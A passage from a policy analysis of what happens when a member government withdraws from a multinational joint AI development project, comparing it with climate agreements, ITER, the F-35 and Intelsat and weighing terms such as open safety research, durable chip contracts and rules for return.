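| One of five parts of the key | Nobody replaces it | Nobody replaces it, and the government may seize the weights |
| 1,200 staff | Up to 900, if the project can pay them | Up to 400 |
| $400 million of safety research | $100 million | Up to $100 million, published work only |
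| Inspection of all large data centres | Only sites with the project's chips, plus volunteers | None |

The earlier limit on how far carrying on may raise the chance of an exit, 1/(1 − *s*), can also be applied here. Under the indifferent government, the bodies that carry on offset 15 per cent of the loss of money, which gives a limit of 1.18, and 43 per cent of the loss of chips, which gives 1.76. The case for carrying on therefore looks much better if the project most needs chips. Under the hostile government, these bodies offset almost nothing except some research, so carrying on would be worth little even if it didn't make an exit any more likely.

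### Where the climate comparison fails

Most of the evidence on keeping up international participation after a national government withdraws comes from climate policy, and it makes withdrawal from a joint AI project look easier to repair than it would be.

Country A's yearly subscription is more than 300 times what Bloomberg paid the climate secretariat in 2026. A donor who replaced it every year would have to be among the richest people in the world and willing to spend much of their fortune.

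The assets are also more sensitive than, for example, California's methods of managing its power grid, which it can share with Denmark without any government objecting. Belfield rejects even CERN and ITER as models for frontier AI, because their work is mainly scientific and has little military use, whereas advanced AI may be a vital strategic asset. Belfield prefers the model of the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and its allies get technology and contracts according to how much they pay.

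The F-35 programme is also a precedent for ties that outlast membership. When the United States removed Turkey in 2019 for buying Russian air defences, Turkish companies went on making parts for about three years. The United States allowed this because it needed time to find other suppliers, and the companies' own wishes had little influence.

A few companies hold most of what a joint AI project would need. Forethought notes that almost all advanced AI chips are in private hands, and the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 15 per cent for China and 5 per cent for the EU (Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, 2025). This concentration makes it easier to continue a project if the government is indifferent to it, because three or four companies could keep most of the chips available. It also makes it easier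 for a government to stop the project, because it could shut off most of the chips by writing to a few companies. A president who wanted to silence We Are Still In, which had nearly 4,000 members, would have had to deal with thousands of mayors, bishops and chief executives.

An exit from an AI project can also create a competitor, whereas a country that leaves the Paris Agreement takes away only its own effort. Under Forethought's draft, Country A's companies would have agreed not to train the largest models on their own. An exit would free them to do so, with people who had learned from the project and chips that the project no longer rented.

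### What a four-year absence would cost

The first American exit from the Paris Agreement did limited lasting damage, partly because climate policy moves slowly. The United States also rejoined ITER before anyone had started building the reactor.

AI changes much faster. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and by Belfield's figures GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation to train. Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. A country that had left a joint project in 2019 and returned in 2023 would have found hardly any of its old models or methods still in use. Given how long chips last, hardly any of those it had paid for would have remained either.

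Finke takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a four-year absence is nearly seven times as long as that lead.

Whether a withdrawal does more harm to the project or to the departing member depends on which member leaves. Country A has its own leading companies, so it might not fall behind at all, but the project would, particularly after a hostile exit. By the time Country A wanted to return, the project might have little to offer it, an obstacle to re-entry that did not arise with the Paris Agreement. A smaller member without such companies would itself fall behind. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, so any of the other four members would have to buy what it used to help make if it left.

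Catching up is usually cheaper than leading, because latecomers can copy published methods and buy better chips. Petropoulos and colleagues cite the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively few resources, as a sign that newcomers still have a chance. This makes an absence less damaging for research but not for governance. A country that spent those four years outside would have had no vote on which models to release or what counted as safe, and could not change those decisions later.

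### Terms to agree before anyone leaves

Members can make an exit less damaging by agreeing in advance what happens to everyone else. Five kinds of terms look worth considering, though none would do much against a determined hostile government.

The project would keep open safety work apart from restricted work by giving its published research a separate budget, staff and computers. Researchers in a country that left could then carry on much as the tokamak physics groups did, and in the United States their work would stay exempt from export controls.

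Some of the most useful safety research needs access to the strongest models, so the open part of the project might end up with the less important questions. The project could reduce this problem by running outside researchers' experiments for them and sending back the results without the weights. Somebody would have to check the results first, because they might sometimes help a rival build a better model. This term is still the most promising of the five, because it needs little money and a government has few reasons to stop it.

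**Staff could stay as individuals.** If the project employed people directly instead of borrowing them from national laboratories, a government's withdrawal would not automatically end their jobs. In the hypothetical, this could save up to 300 more posts if the withdrawing government were indifferent. The other members could also promise residence permits to staff who wanted to move.

Security services would object that a person whose government has turned against the project is an obvious target for pressure, especially if they have family in their home country. That worry is fair for someone who handles the model weights, but it is a poor reason to dismiss someone who studies published models. The project could therefore move people to less sensitive work before considering dismissal.

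**The agreement should offer partner status to laboratories, universities and states.** They would join under their own names, as state health departments joined the WHO's outbreak network, and would keep that status if their national government withdrew. The council should be able to admit them by majority vote, whereas ITER requires unanimity.

The main objection is the risk of leaks. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought that a project with several countries would find it hard, if not impossible, to keep the technology from spreading, and that this could ruin the whole idea. Partners in a country that has left are riskier still, because their government no longer owes the project any protection and can order a national laboratory to hand over what the laboratory knows. The remaining members would be right to keep such partners away from the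 model weights.

With that limit, partner status is useful for universities but less so for national laboratories, which would need permission anyway. States have few chips or AI researchers of their own outside their public universities, so they could help mainly by approving data centres and sharing the information that developers have to give them.

**The project could write contracts that survive an exit.** It could rent chips on four-year contracts that would stay in force even if the owner's country withdrew. ITER has similarly honoured its existing contracts with British companies. Members could also require a departing government to pay its share of spending already authorised, as Intelsat did, so that the project could still afford the chips it had ordered.

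One objection is that companies would be helping a foreign project without a public mandate. Voters in Country A elected a government that left, and a few boards of directors would in effect decide to stay. The objection is weak as long as the companies only rent out chips, since companies make such decisions whenever they sell abroad, but it becomes strong if they help decide what the project builds. Forethought's rule that companies may own shares but not vote is a sensible answer.

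The other objection seems more serious, because contracts of this kind would reward leaving. Under the indifferent government in the hypothetical, Country A saves $4 billion a year while its companies still earn about $1.8 billion from the project. The members could discourage withdrawal by giving their own companies first claim on new contracts, so that Country A's companies would earn less as their old contracts ran out.

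Contracts also give little protection from export controls, since a company that cannot get a licence has a good excuse for not delivering. Depending less on any one country would be safer. If the project replaced 100,000 of Country A's 300,000 chips with chips rented from owners in other member countries at a price 20 per cent higher, it would pay an extra $280 million a year, less than 3 per cent of the budget. After a hostile exit it could run about 280,000 chips instead of 200,000. That looks like cheap insurance, although a large member might refuse to pay 40 per cent of the costs if it hosted fewer of the chips.

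The agreement could let a former member return after a security review and a vote of three of the four remaining members, with access to restricted work only after a year or two. Everyone would know the terms in advance, and no single member could block a return out of resentment or demand a favour for allowing it.

Partners may still not want to share anything sensitive with a country that has left once, and an easy return could make leaving more tempting. An entry fee would be only a weak deterrent. Country A would save $16 billion in subscriptions over a four-year absence, so it would still keep $12 billion after paying a fee equal to a full year's subscription. The two-year delay before it regained full access would probably matter more, because AI changes so quickly.

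Regular renegotiation might prevent some exits. Intelsat's founders signed interim agreements in 1964 and promised to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973. This let them start quickly on terms that favoured the United States, and gave the other members a date by which they could hope for better terms. If most withdrawals are attempts to win changes, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate, a joint AI project could give unhappy members a way to bargain without leaving by reviewing votes and payments every two or three years. The largest member would use each review to ask for more, but it could do that anyway by threatening to leave.
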